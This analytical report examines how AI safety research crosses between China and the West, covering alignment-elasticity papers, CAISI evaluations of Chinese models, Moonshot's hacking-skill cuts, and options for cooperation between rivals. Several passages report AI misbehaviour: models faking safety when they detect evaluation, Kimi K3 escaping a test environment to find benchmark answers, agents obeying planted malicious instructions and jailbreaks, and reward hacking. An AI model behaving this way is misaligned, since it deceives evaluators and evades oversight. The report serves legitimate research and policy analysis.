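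*size of dataset × change in the model's fit to it ≈ constant*

If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data would worsen roughly 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

In one of two tests of the idea, the researchers trained models in stages and then taught each version to imitate the answers of another. Training a later version to imitate an earlier one produced a smaller error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. They take this as evidence that going backwards is easier. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The error also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it is an imperfect measure of resistance.

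The other experiment is more persuasive. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour and then up to 2,000 examples of bad behaviour. Models with more good training started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in those with more pretraining. None of the models had more than 13 billion parameters, so the experiments did not show whether leading models behave the same way. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the resources to test the effect throughout pretraining and alignment, and that their theory relies on an assumption about how the data are distributed.

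The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. The conference uses double-blind review, so the award is good evidence of the paper's quality but weaker evidence that people who know where it comes from will use it.

British researchers did use the Peking group's finding on elasticity. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes staff of Cambridge, Oxford and the AI Security Institute, cites the group for the finding that models "mechanistically resist further training", and gives this as a reason to improve behaviour during pretraining. The Western team stated the Chinese result more confidently than Ji and colleagues had, since they described elasticity only as "a possible mechanism".

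Tice and colleagues then pretrained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. In one version, about 1 per cent of the pretraining text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well. After identical safety training, and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, that version chose the misaligned option in 9 per cent of test questions, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. This fits the idea that pretraining has lasting effects. But the version pretrained on extra stories about misbehaving AI also became less misaligned than the ordinary version after safety training, the opposite of what a simple theory of elasticity would predict. Neither result reproduces the Peking experiments, because Tice and colleagues did not test how quickly bad examples undo good training.

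A closer test came from Tsinghua University and the University of Tokyo. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, also found that later training readily reverses earlier training, both for safety and for the emotional tone of a model's answers. But they explain it differently. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on the model is:

*rebound = −a × N₁ + (1 − a) × N₂*

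Here a is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. N₁ measures how narrowly its aligned answers cluster around a few possibilities, and N₂ does the same for its misaligned answers. If N₁ and N₂ are both 0.5 and the model gives aligned answers 90 per cent of the time, the rebound is −0.4, a pull towards misalignment. At 10 per cent, the rebound is +0.4, a pull towards alignment. The Peking theory predicts a return to the behaviour learned in pretraining, whereas this one predicts a pull away from whichever extreme the model has reached.

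Huang and colleagues criticise earlier accounts of this kind, including the Peking one, as "largely static" because they describe how a model's output shifts but not how training produces the shift. The most specific criticism of the Peking theory thus came from researchers in China and Japan, and it concerned the theory's content. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory by extending elasticity from whole datasets to single training examples, and finds that the examples furthest from the model's own predictions do the most to pull the model back. Later work has supported the basic pattern, but its cause is still unsettled.

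A Western paper posted in June 2024, the same month as the Peking group's, makes an unusually good comparison. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind argued that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answers, which makes it easy to undo. Their paper also won a top award at a major conference in 2025. Someone could count how often American safety papers cite each paper, but the Princeton group also proposed a practical remedy, which could bring their paper more citations regardless of country.

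### Models that notice a test

*Evaluation Faking*, another Fudan paper, reported in May 2025 that some AI systems recognise when they are being tested and behave more safely as a result. The effect was more common in more capable systems. Giving a system a basic memory made it 2.55 times as likely to recognise the test and raised its safety score by 28.2 per cent. If this is right, a green rating from any country's evaluators, including the Shanghai laboratory, may be too generous.

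Western researchers were reaching similar conclusions at about the same time. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had written that models regularly identified test prompts as tests, and had included two examples from OpenAI's o3. When several groups report similar findings within months, a reader can accept the conclusion without relying on the Chinese paper. Citing only the Western work would then give the Chinese authors less credit, but readers would still learn of the warning.

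Not all researchers accepted the phenomenon. Uuk and colleagues judged that the evidence up to mid-2025 counted weakly against models having situational awareness, a broader property that includes recognising tests. The soundest study they reviewed did not find it, and models in the studies that did might have been repeating memorised facts about themselves.

### Chinese work in the International AI Safety Report

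The *International AI Safety Report* is a good place to look for uptake because its writers, who include people from both China and the West, try to summarise the best evidence for governments. Its section on loss of control cites a survey of alignment research by Jiaming Ji and colleagues three times: on how developers can give a model the wrong goal, on how a model can learn the wrong lesson from training, and on alignment as an unsolved problem. Several of the survey's authors also wrote the paper on elasticity.

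Another of the survey's authors is K. Y. Ng, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI belongs to the Report's writing group. In the chemistry study by Qiu and colleagues, personal links of this kind were associated with many more citations. The link does not show that Ng chose the reference, and the writers might have cited the survey anyway because it is well known and covers the whole field.

Chinese safety research is nevertheless scarce in that part of the Report. Of the 102 references numbered 726 to 827, which run from AI deception to over-reliance on AI, only the alignment survey is clearly a Chinese study of AI safety. Three others are about AI and jobs in China. Chinese institutions contributed to about 12 per cent of the world's safety articles in ETO's data, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because about half of the 102 references concern the labour market and many of the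 rest are about psychology or medicine. A fair count would cover the chapters on technical safety and adjust for topic and quality.

### Findings from companies and from other countries

Chinese companies have begun to publish more about safety, but it is too early to say how their findings will be received abroad. In October 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter covered DeepSeek's efforts to stop AI agents from reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task, and Moonshot's limits on its Kimi model's hacking abilities. The following month, the developer Z.AI and Concordia AI published a plan for managing the risks of open-weight models (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The plan can influence other companies, but it contains no result for them to reproduce.

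Safety findings from Chinese companies will be hard for foreign readers to trust, because readers may suspect a company both of serving the state and of advertising its product. The second suspicion applies equally to OpenAI or Google, so comparing how readers receive similar claims by Chinese and American companies about their own models would help show how much the first suspicion matters.

The Report, which is written for governments, also cites work from outside both China and the West. Its references on over-reliance include *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 preprint by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues. Qazi works at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, far from the main centres of AI safety research. The Report included the study even though it had not been peer reviewed, which the Fudan group's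 critics had treated as a reason to doubt that group's work.

The Pakistani study's finding was easier to accept than the Fudan one. Earlier research had already shown that people rely too much on automated advice, and the finding did not contradict any company's assessment of its own models. A better comparison for the Fudan claim would be an equally surprising self-replication result from Singapore or India, obtained with the same models.

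## How to judge a foreign safety finding on its merits

A statistical discount based on a finding's origin can be fair when readers cannot easily check the finding, but they should hold domestic research to the same standard and give origin less weight as they learn more about the work. Disliking a country's government is not a reason to think that a laboratory there measured something wrongly.

### When origin is fair evidence

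Publication incentives often depend more on the type of institution than on the country. Academics everywhere gain from striking results, and some Chinese universities paid cash bonuses for papers until the government told them to stop in 2020. A company that tests its own model has the opposite incentive, since finding a serious danger could delay the launch. Readers have some reason, then, to be wary of alarming claims from universities and reassuring ones from developers. The low ratings that OpenAI and Google gave their own models for self-replication therefore deserved as much scrutiny as Fudan University's warning.

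Retraction rates are weaker evidence than they look. Suppose journals retracted 30 of every 10,000 papers from country A and 5 of every 10,000 from country B. A's rate is six times as high, but 99.70 per cent of its papers stand, compared with 99.95 per cent of B's. The retractions alone would justify only a quarter of a percentage point less trust in a typical paper from A. The true gap in reliability could be larger, because journals miss many bad papers, or smaller, if editors look harder for fraud in papers from countries with a poor reputation. Much AI safety work also appears in preprints and company reports. Journals cannot retract a system card, so an American company's lack of retractions is little evidence that its reports are reliable.

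State limits on publication mainly affect which results appear. Suppose an institute tests 20 models and finds 10 dangerous, but officials let it publish only 2 of those 10 results along with all 10 reassuring ones. Every published result is correct, but a reader who counts them would conclude that 17 per cent of the models are dangerous, when the true figure is 50 per cent. Censorship is therefore a good reason to distrust totals and the absence of warnings. It is a weaker reason to doubt a single published warning, because officials had more reason to suppress it than to invent it.

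American evaluators may face political limits too. The US government tests AI models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a letter to the commerce secretary, Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, asked why CAISI had reportedly been unable to publish some assessments and complained that it no longer published results on censorship in Chinese models. The letter relies on press reports, but CAISI's own publications confirm part of the complaint. CAISI published censorship results for Chinese models in September and December 2025 but left them out of its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Such results usually make Chinese models look worse, so if politics explains their absence, political pressure does not always favour the evaluator's own country.

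Developers in any country have an interest in how their own models score, so it is fair to be cautious about the results they report. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) judged it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Yet CAISI got the same score as DeepSeek when it repeated one of the company's tests. A company can make its model look better by choosing which tests to report, even if every number it publishes is accurate.

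### How much a replication changes

Suppose a laboratory gives a domestic finding a 50 per cent chance of being true and a similar foreign one a 30 per cent chance. Another group then repeats each experiment. A replication succeeds 80 per cent of the time if the finding is true, and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. Each success multiplies the odds that the finding is true by the same number:

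*0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16*

The domestic finding therefore goes from odds of 1 to 16, and the foreign one from about 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7) to 6.9. In percentages:

| Finding | Before | After one success | After two successes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 50% | 94% | 99.6% | 17% |
| Foreign | 30% | 87% | 99.1% | 8% |

One successful replication cuts the gap between the findings from 20 percentage points to 7, and a second cuts it to half a point. The discount therefore does the most harm when it prevents a replication. If the laboratory replicates only findings it considers at least 40 per cent likely to be true, it will not test the foreign one, and its estimate will stay at 30 per cent even if the finding is true.

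Replicating the foreign finding can be worth more than replicating the domestic one, even though it is less likely to succeed. Suppose both findings are warnings, and acting on either costs 35 but prevents a loss of 100 if the warning is true. The laboratory would already act on the domestic warning, so replicating it helps only if the replication fails, which saves the cost of acting. The laboratory would ignore the foreign warning, so replicating it helps only if the replication succeeds and leads the laboratory to act. On average, a replication is worth about 14 for the foreign warning and 10 for the domestic one. If acting cost 60, the laboratory would not act on either warning without a replication, so the domestic replication would be worth more because it is more likely to succeed.

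The factor of 16 holds only if the replication can catch the original team's mistakes. A group that reruns the same code will reproduce any bug in it. If that raised the chance of a false success from 5 to 40 per cent, a success would only double the odds that the foreign finding is true, raising its probability from 30 to 46 per cent. Writing new code or new test questions takes longer but provides much stronger evidence.

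### Checks a reader can make

| Check | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Released code and data | Whether the reported numbers follow from the authors' method | Whether the method measures the danger they describe |
| Open weights | How the published model behaves | How its developer trained it, and how other versions behave |
| Blind review | Whether the paper convinced experts who did not know its origin | Whether the data are genuine |
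| Preregistration, a public plan made before the experiment | Whether the authors chose their tests after seeing the results | Whether they chose good tests |
| Rerunning by a third party | Whether the result depends on the original team | Errors in a method that both teams used |
| Tests in several languages | Whether the result holds for people who write in another language | Why the languages differ |

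Several of these checks concern different kinds of openness. In testimony for Congress, the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich separately compared the openness of DeepSeek's research, models, evaluations and data with that of other leading models. If a company publishes a model's weights but keeps the training data secret, outsiders can measure what the model does but cannot confirm what the company trained it on.

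Testing in only one language can make a correct foreign result look wrong. CAISI asked Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking politically sensitive questions in four languages. The model agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An evaluator working only in English would have called the model relatively uncensored, even though it was highly censored in Chinese. Safeguards may also vary by language, so an American team that fails to reproduce a Chinese group's jailbreak in English should try the original Chinese prompts before rejecting the finding.

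Blind review can reduce the advantage of famous institutions, but reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so it is more useful for deciding which findings to replicate than which to rely on. A reader with little time should begin with the test questions and then run the code on a few examples.

### Moonshot's claim about Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI reported that it had deliberately weakened the hacking skills of its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the simulated tasks the model practised on, while keeping general coding skills. It did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

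Moonshot compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills, using an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores as percentages, all of which are consistent with a test of only 21 tasks.

| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
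| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% | 17 |
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |

If the test did have 21 tasks and Moonshot ran each once, the two versions failed six tasks between them, and the claim rests on a difference of two. With six failures in total, two equally skilled versions would differ by at least two tasks about two-thirds of the time by chance alone. The scores support the claim that the released model hacks better than Kimi K3 much more strongly than the claim that removing the material weakened the released model. Moonshot could resolve this by publishing the number of tasks and attempts.

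The claim is still plausible, because a model usually becomes worse at a subject when its developer removes material about it. Moonshot had reasons to appear careful, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before and Washington had accused the company of using banned chips. But an American company under pressure from regulators would have a similar motive, and Moonshot published the inconvenient result that its new model far outscored the old one.

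Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company can check its figures without them. Once the weights are out, outsiders can test the model more extensively. They should test it in both English and Chinese, since a filter might miss material in one of them, and block internet access, because Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August to look up a benchmark's answers. The testers will also need expensive equipment. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Maier expects the new model to share its base. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips.

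Even with public weights, outsiders could not repeat the comparison with the unfiltered version, because publishing that version would defeat the purpose of removing the material. Comparing the new model with Kimi K3 does not help much, because Moonshot also gave the new model far more training.

Moonshot could let an outside evaluator test both versions on its own computers. It could also train two small models, one with the hacking material and one without, and publish both, since neither would be very dangerous. Several such pairs would show how much results vary between otherwise identical training runs. However, a filter that works on small models might affect a large one differently.

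Once outsiders have the weights, they can test how long the protection lasts without needing further help from Moonshot. They could train the released model on a little hacking material and measure how quickly its hacking skills improve. If a few hundred examples were enough to make it good at hacking, removing such material would do little to stop a determined attacker, even if Moonshot's original comparison was correct. Outsiders should run these tests on secure computers and keep the retrained weights private.

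### American evaluations of Chinese models

When a government evaluates a rival's models, readers have to decide whether to trust the evaluation as well as the model. CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, evaluates leading Chinese models under President Trump's AI Action Plan. In its first such evaluation, in September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

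CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. Under a common jailbreaking technique, the same model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Announcing the findings, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI was more careful, warning that the measurements had "methodological limitations" and did not show any model to be superior in general, as quoted in MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

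Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political "hit piece". Hartford develops uncensored open models and so has an interest in the dispute. Some of the objections are sound:

- CAISI used private benchmarks that outsiders cannot reproduce.
- It checked whether models repeated Chinese government narratives but not whether they repeated American ones.
- It left out other open models, such as Llama and Mistral, so readers cannot tell whether weak safeguards are a problem with DeepSeek or with open models generally.

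CAISI did include one American open-weight family, OpenAI's gpt-oss, which partly answers the last objection. But its summary gives only an average for the American models, not a separate result for gpt-oss. Private benchmarks are also useful because developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A second evaluator with access to the private questions could check the results without making the questions public.

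Hartford also suggests running DeepSeek on a private computer and watching its network traffic to confirm that it sends no data to China. That is a useful test for spyware, but CAISI's summary did not allege any, and network traffic does not show how easily a model can be jailbroken. The jailbreaking result is one of the easiest for a sceptic to check, because anyone can download the same DeepSeek model and try new malicious requests on it.

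CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro answered some of the criticism. The centre says it chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, but readers can't verify this unless it publishes the list in advance. The table shows some of the scores.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Source of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 100% | Public |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 96% | Public |
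| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 79% | Non-public set from the ARC Prize Foundation |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 78% | CAISI's private set |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% (partly estimated) | 71% | CAISI, using Arizona State University's challenges |

The ARC-AGI-2 result is especially useful because a private foundation wrote the questions, so readers don't have to trust the US government to choose them. It supports CAISI's view that DeepSeek's own figures made the model look better than it is. The result does not show whether DeepSeek trained on public questions or is just weaker at this kind of reasoning.

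The size of the gap depends partly on how CAISI combined the scores. It weighted five subjects equally, so the single hacking benchmark counted as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined. In a simple average, DeepSeek trails GPT-5.5 by 20 percentage points if every subject counts equally and by 14 if every benchmark does. CAISI instead used a model that adjusts for the difficulty of each question, but it still weighted the subjects equally. Either weighting is defensible, and readers can calculate both averages because CAISI published the separate scores.

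Some headlines went further than the evidence. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that Chinese models were losing ground. But CAISI wrote that the American lead tends to be about eight months, and a steady lead would mean China was keeping pace. By August, Khanna was citing estimates of three to six months.

CAISI has also published results that favour Chinese developers. In 2025 it found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one, but in 2026 it found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called the Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and described its safeguards and security as "mixed". These findings make CAISI's unfavourable results more credible, because an agency that wanted only to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish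 them. They do not justify Lutnick's broader conclusions.

In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in a simulated attack on a company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open Weight AI Model Kimi K3 Completes Simulated Network Attack*. With only ten attempts, the 95 per cent interval for its rate of completing the attack is wide, from roughly 0.3 to 45 per cent.

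On a separate test of writing exploits, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent and the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent. Shen (2026) notes in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the evaluators did not name those American models. Outsiders can therefore retest Kimi K3 but cannot reproduce the comparison, and Moonshot's claim about its filtered model has the same problem.

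*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the private evaluator Irregular, found Kimi K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 in long hacking tasks. This is compatible with the results of the two government institutes, which also ranked Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2. The agreement matters more than guesses about motive, because a sceptic could find a political motive for almost any score. A low score suits officials who want to show that America is ahead, while those who want to restrict Chinese models as dangerous would prefer a high one.

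### Chinese evaluations of American models

Chinese evaluators have a harder task because the leading American models are closed. Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2026 tests of such models relied on versions that the developers control. A developer can change a model or add filters around it after the test, so a later failure to replicate might not mean that the Chinese team was wrong. Evaluators can help by recording the exact version and test date and saving every answer. The American companies keep their old weights and could repeat the tests themselves.

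A change in a test can also look like a change in the models being tested. In July 2026 Concordia AI launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of leading models, and the following month it reported that risk scores had risen severalfold. A reader should check whether Concordia gave old and new models the same questions before concluding that the models became that much more dangerous. When CAISI expanded its censorship test, it warned that the new scores were not comparable with the old ones.

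Chinese state-affiliated bodies can publish critical findings. One such think tank reported that most of the coding models it tested lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. The report would be weaker evidence of candor if most of the models that performed poorly were foreign.

American and Chinese evaluators could test their impartiality by separately running the same questions on the same open-weight models. Suppose the American team scores an American model at 80 and a Chinese one at 60, while the Chinese team scores them at 74 and 66. The American team finds a gap of 20 points and the Chinese team a gap of 8, and the 12-point difference could come from bias on either side or from different settings. If both teams published the models' answers, a third evaluator, in Singapore for example, could mark them without knowing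 which model or country each came from.

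## Which research cooperation can continue between rivals

When evaluators exchange tests or results with a rival, the danger depends on the subject. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) compares four kinds of technical safety work by the harm that cooperation could do. None of the 22 researchers who wrote it gave a Chinese affiliation, so it is mainly a Western account of the risks.

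Cooperation can mean either coordination or collaboration. Countries coordinate when they agree on a goal and pursue it separately, as ministers from 27 countries and the European Union did in a 2024 statement in Seoul. They collaborate when they do the work together, as the American and British safety institutes did when they tested OpenAI's o1 model that year. The difference now matters legally, because the US National Science Foundation's ban on funding work with listed institutions doesn't stop an American team from running a published Chinese test on its own.

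### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks:

- The work could make AI systems everywhere more capable, including in harmful ways.
- It could help a rival catch up.
- It could expose secrets about something other than AI. Estimating what an AI-assisted cyberattack would do to a country's networks, for example, may require detailed knowledge of those networks.
- It could give a partner a chance to do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

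The table gives their ratings.

| Kind of work | Raises capabilities everywhere | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
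| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are agreed procedures and statements of good practice, such as a company's plan for managing dangerous models or a common definition of an AI incident. They mostly record what all sides already know, so cooperating on them reveals little. The danger is that governments and companies use standards to advance their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues cite Chinese organisations that promoted favourable standards at the International Telecommunication Union, after which China could impose them on foreign companies, though they consider such cases exceptional.

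Verification means confirming a claim, such as how much computing power a company used to train a model. It can be limited to facts that both sides have agreed to disclose. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still notice what security equipment it has, and a partner who helps design the verification system might build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these systems in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

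Evaluations are riskier because a good evaluator has to get the best possible performance out of a model. For instance, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products. A rival who learns such a technique while testing for danger can use it to make a better model. Tests for weapons or hacking skills also contain expert knowledge of those subjects, which makes them much harder to share than tests for bias or false statements.

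Infrastructure includes both testing software and shared computers. A partner could use a shared computing cluster to build something harmful, but general testing software such as Britain's Inspect carries much less risk, as Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge. The rating for the whole category is therefore a poor guide to any one project.

The researchers based the ratings on their own judgement and did not try to measure the benefits of cooperation. Two of them worked for the Safe AI Forum, which organises meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, so they had some interest in finding areas where cooperation is safe. The ratings date from April 2025, and models have become much better at hacking since then, so a joint test of hacking skills would probably deserve a worse rating today.

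The safest work to share, such as protocols, contains the least new research because it records existing knowledge. Surprising results about dangerous models usually come from evaluations. If governments allowed only the safest work, researchers would agree on definitions but learn little about each other's findings.

### The case against cooperation

American opponents of cooperation regard their country's lead as a safety measure in itself. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said attackers were already using those models. On this view, anything that narrows the lead makes the world more dangerous, even if it was meant to improve safety.

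Safety research often makes models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a model using people's ratings of its answers. They use this method to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also made chatbots much better at following ordinary instructions. A developer that learns how to stop an AI agent from deceiving its users can also deploy that agent sooner, perhaps for military use.

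Opponents of joint work also doubt that the United States would get much in return. An American partner would normally publish its findings, while a Chinese institute might need official permission to send incident records abroad. This concern is one reason for the bills in Congress that would ban joint work.

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. Some people in China go further and see Western talk of safety as a means of containing China. They argue that the leading country declares the technology dangerous, writes the tests, and then uses a rival's poor score to justify keeping out the rival's products, while its own companies carry on. On this view, a Chinese institute that shared its test results would be supplying evidence for the next restriction.

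Some American actions support this reading. Commerce Secretary Lutnick used CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek to tell people not to rely on foreign AI. Bessent praised a new understanding with China on military AI and, in the same interview, defended limits on China's access to chips, which Washington had tightened earlier that week.

But these examples show officials using safety findings, not researchers inventing them. Much of the best-known Western evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI comes from tests of American models, and researchers who mainly wanted to contain China would have little reason to embarrass American companies. It is also hard to see why Chinese scientists would give similar warnings to Chinese audiences if the research were mainly meant to contain China.

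### The case for cooperation

Supporters point out that an AI accident can spread beyond the country where it began. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, the United States and China both agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". If a Chinese developer lost control of a model that could attack computer networks, American hospitals might be among the victims. The United States would therefore gain if the developer learned how to prevent such an accident, even if China gave nothing in exchange.

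The Cold War provides a precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues note that these early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. The two countries later worked together on ways to measure each other's nuclear tests, which helped them reach arms control agreements.

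Cooperation may also prevent mistakes about a rival's intentions. A government that doesn't know how its rival tests AI may assume the worst and hurry its own developers, or take an accident for an attack. Supporters in both countries can accept this argument without trusting the other government, because it depends only on each side wanting to avoid a disaster.

Cooperation between rivals doesn't always work well. ITER, an international project to develop fusion power whose partners include several rivals, is nine years behind schedule. Sharing the design of a lock is also easier than sharing a training method that keeps changing.

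### Where the two cases part

Opponents and supporters could agree on how to weigh a proposal and still reach different answers if they disagreed about how much of its lead the United States would lose. Suppose that sharing a test method would cut the yearly chance of a serious accident at a Chinese developer from 5 to 4 per cent, and that such an accident would do the United States 100 units of harm. Sharing would then prevent an expected 1 unit of harm a year. If each week of lost lead did 0.3 units of harm, sharing would be worthwhile if the United States lost two weeks (0.6 units) but not if it lost four (1.2 units).

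Much of the dispute is therefore about facts that researchers could investigate, such as how much a particular safety method improves a model's other abilities. A laboratory could train small models with and without the method, compare them on ordinary tasks and publish only the size of the difference. If the difference were close to zero, supporters of cooperation would have a strong case.

Another consideration is whether the rival would learn the method anyway. Refusing to discuss a published paper protects little except the details missing from it. Withholding those details slows a rival who wants to check the method as well as one who wants to use it.

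The two sides also disagree about whether a developer would use what it learned. Shanghai AI Laboratory has adopted Inspect and built on Western studies of misbehaving models, so Chinese researchers take up foreign safety work. But the laboratory doesn't face the same pressure as a company about to launch a product. Evidence that Chinese companies had changed their models because of a foreign finding would better support the case for cooperation.

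Even people who agree on all the data may disagree about how much a week of American lead is worth, because that depends partly on how bad they think it would be for China to lead.

### The channels that exist

Several channels still carry safety research between China and Western countries. Most of them carry summaries, priorities and warnings rather than new experiments.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it has produced | Who or what is missing |
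|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Independent writers, advised by experts from about 30 countries, including China | An interim report in 2024 and full editions in 2025 and 2026 | American government backing for the 2026 edition |
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 people from 11 countries, including the US and China | A list of research priorities, published in 2025 | Any commitment by governments |
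| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Senior Chinese and Western scientists | Joint statements on dangers and how to prevent them | New experimental results |
| Unofficial expert dialogues | Academics, former officials and some company staff | Personal contacts and policy proposals | A full public record |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Chinese universities, laboratories and state institutes | A Chinese counterpart for foreign institutes | A published joint test with the US or Britain |
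| Network of national AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, Britain, Japan, Kenya and Singapore | Joint tests of AI models | China among the founders |

The International AI Safety Report requires the least from its participants, because its writers rely on evidence they already have. Bucknall and colleagues classify such reviews as protocols, the safest kind of cooperation, although they warn that governments may press for conclusions that suit them. The United States supported the first full edition but declined to back the second, as the chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed to *Time*. American scientists still contributed, so the decision weakened the report's standing with American officials more than it excluded American research.

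Scientists drew up the Singapore Consensus after a meeting in Singapore in April 2025, timed to coincide with the ICLR conference there. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, as did academics from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The Singapore Consensus divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and points out that even competitors have reasons to share some of this work. A list of priorities can indirectly help foreign findings, since readers are more likely to notice a paper on a question the field already agrees is important.

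The International Dialogues on AI Safety may have had that effect. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed several red lines, including a ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval. Nine months later, the Fudan group announced in the title of its paper that AI had passed the "self-replicating red line". The group might have done the experiment anyway, but foreign readers already had a shared term for what it was testing. A later meeting in Venice recommended research on verification, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues examined it.

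Little is public about many of the unofficial dialogues. The *Financial Times* reported that staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has held talks with Tsinghua University since 2019. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a Brookings discussion that October on how the official talks could work. Private meetings produce few papers, but scientists who have met can at least ask each other about surprising results in their work.

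Joint testing has remained mostly among friendly countries. The institutes' network began with a pilot test in November 2024, using Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, a testing tool unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A later exercise covered ten languages, including Mandarin, so the members could test models in Chinese without a Chinese institute, but they lacked the experience of people who do it every day. They could approach the China AI Safety and Development Association, but the two sides would first have to agree on whether "safety" includes political content.

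The two governments also prefer different forums. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI while it keeps talking to Washington, as a foreign ministry spokesman said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel on AI. Beijing may therefore be more receptive than Washington to findings that come through the UN, whoever produced them.

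### Official talks since May 2026

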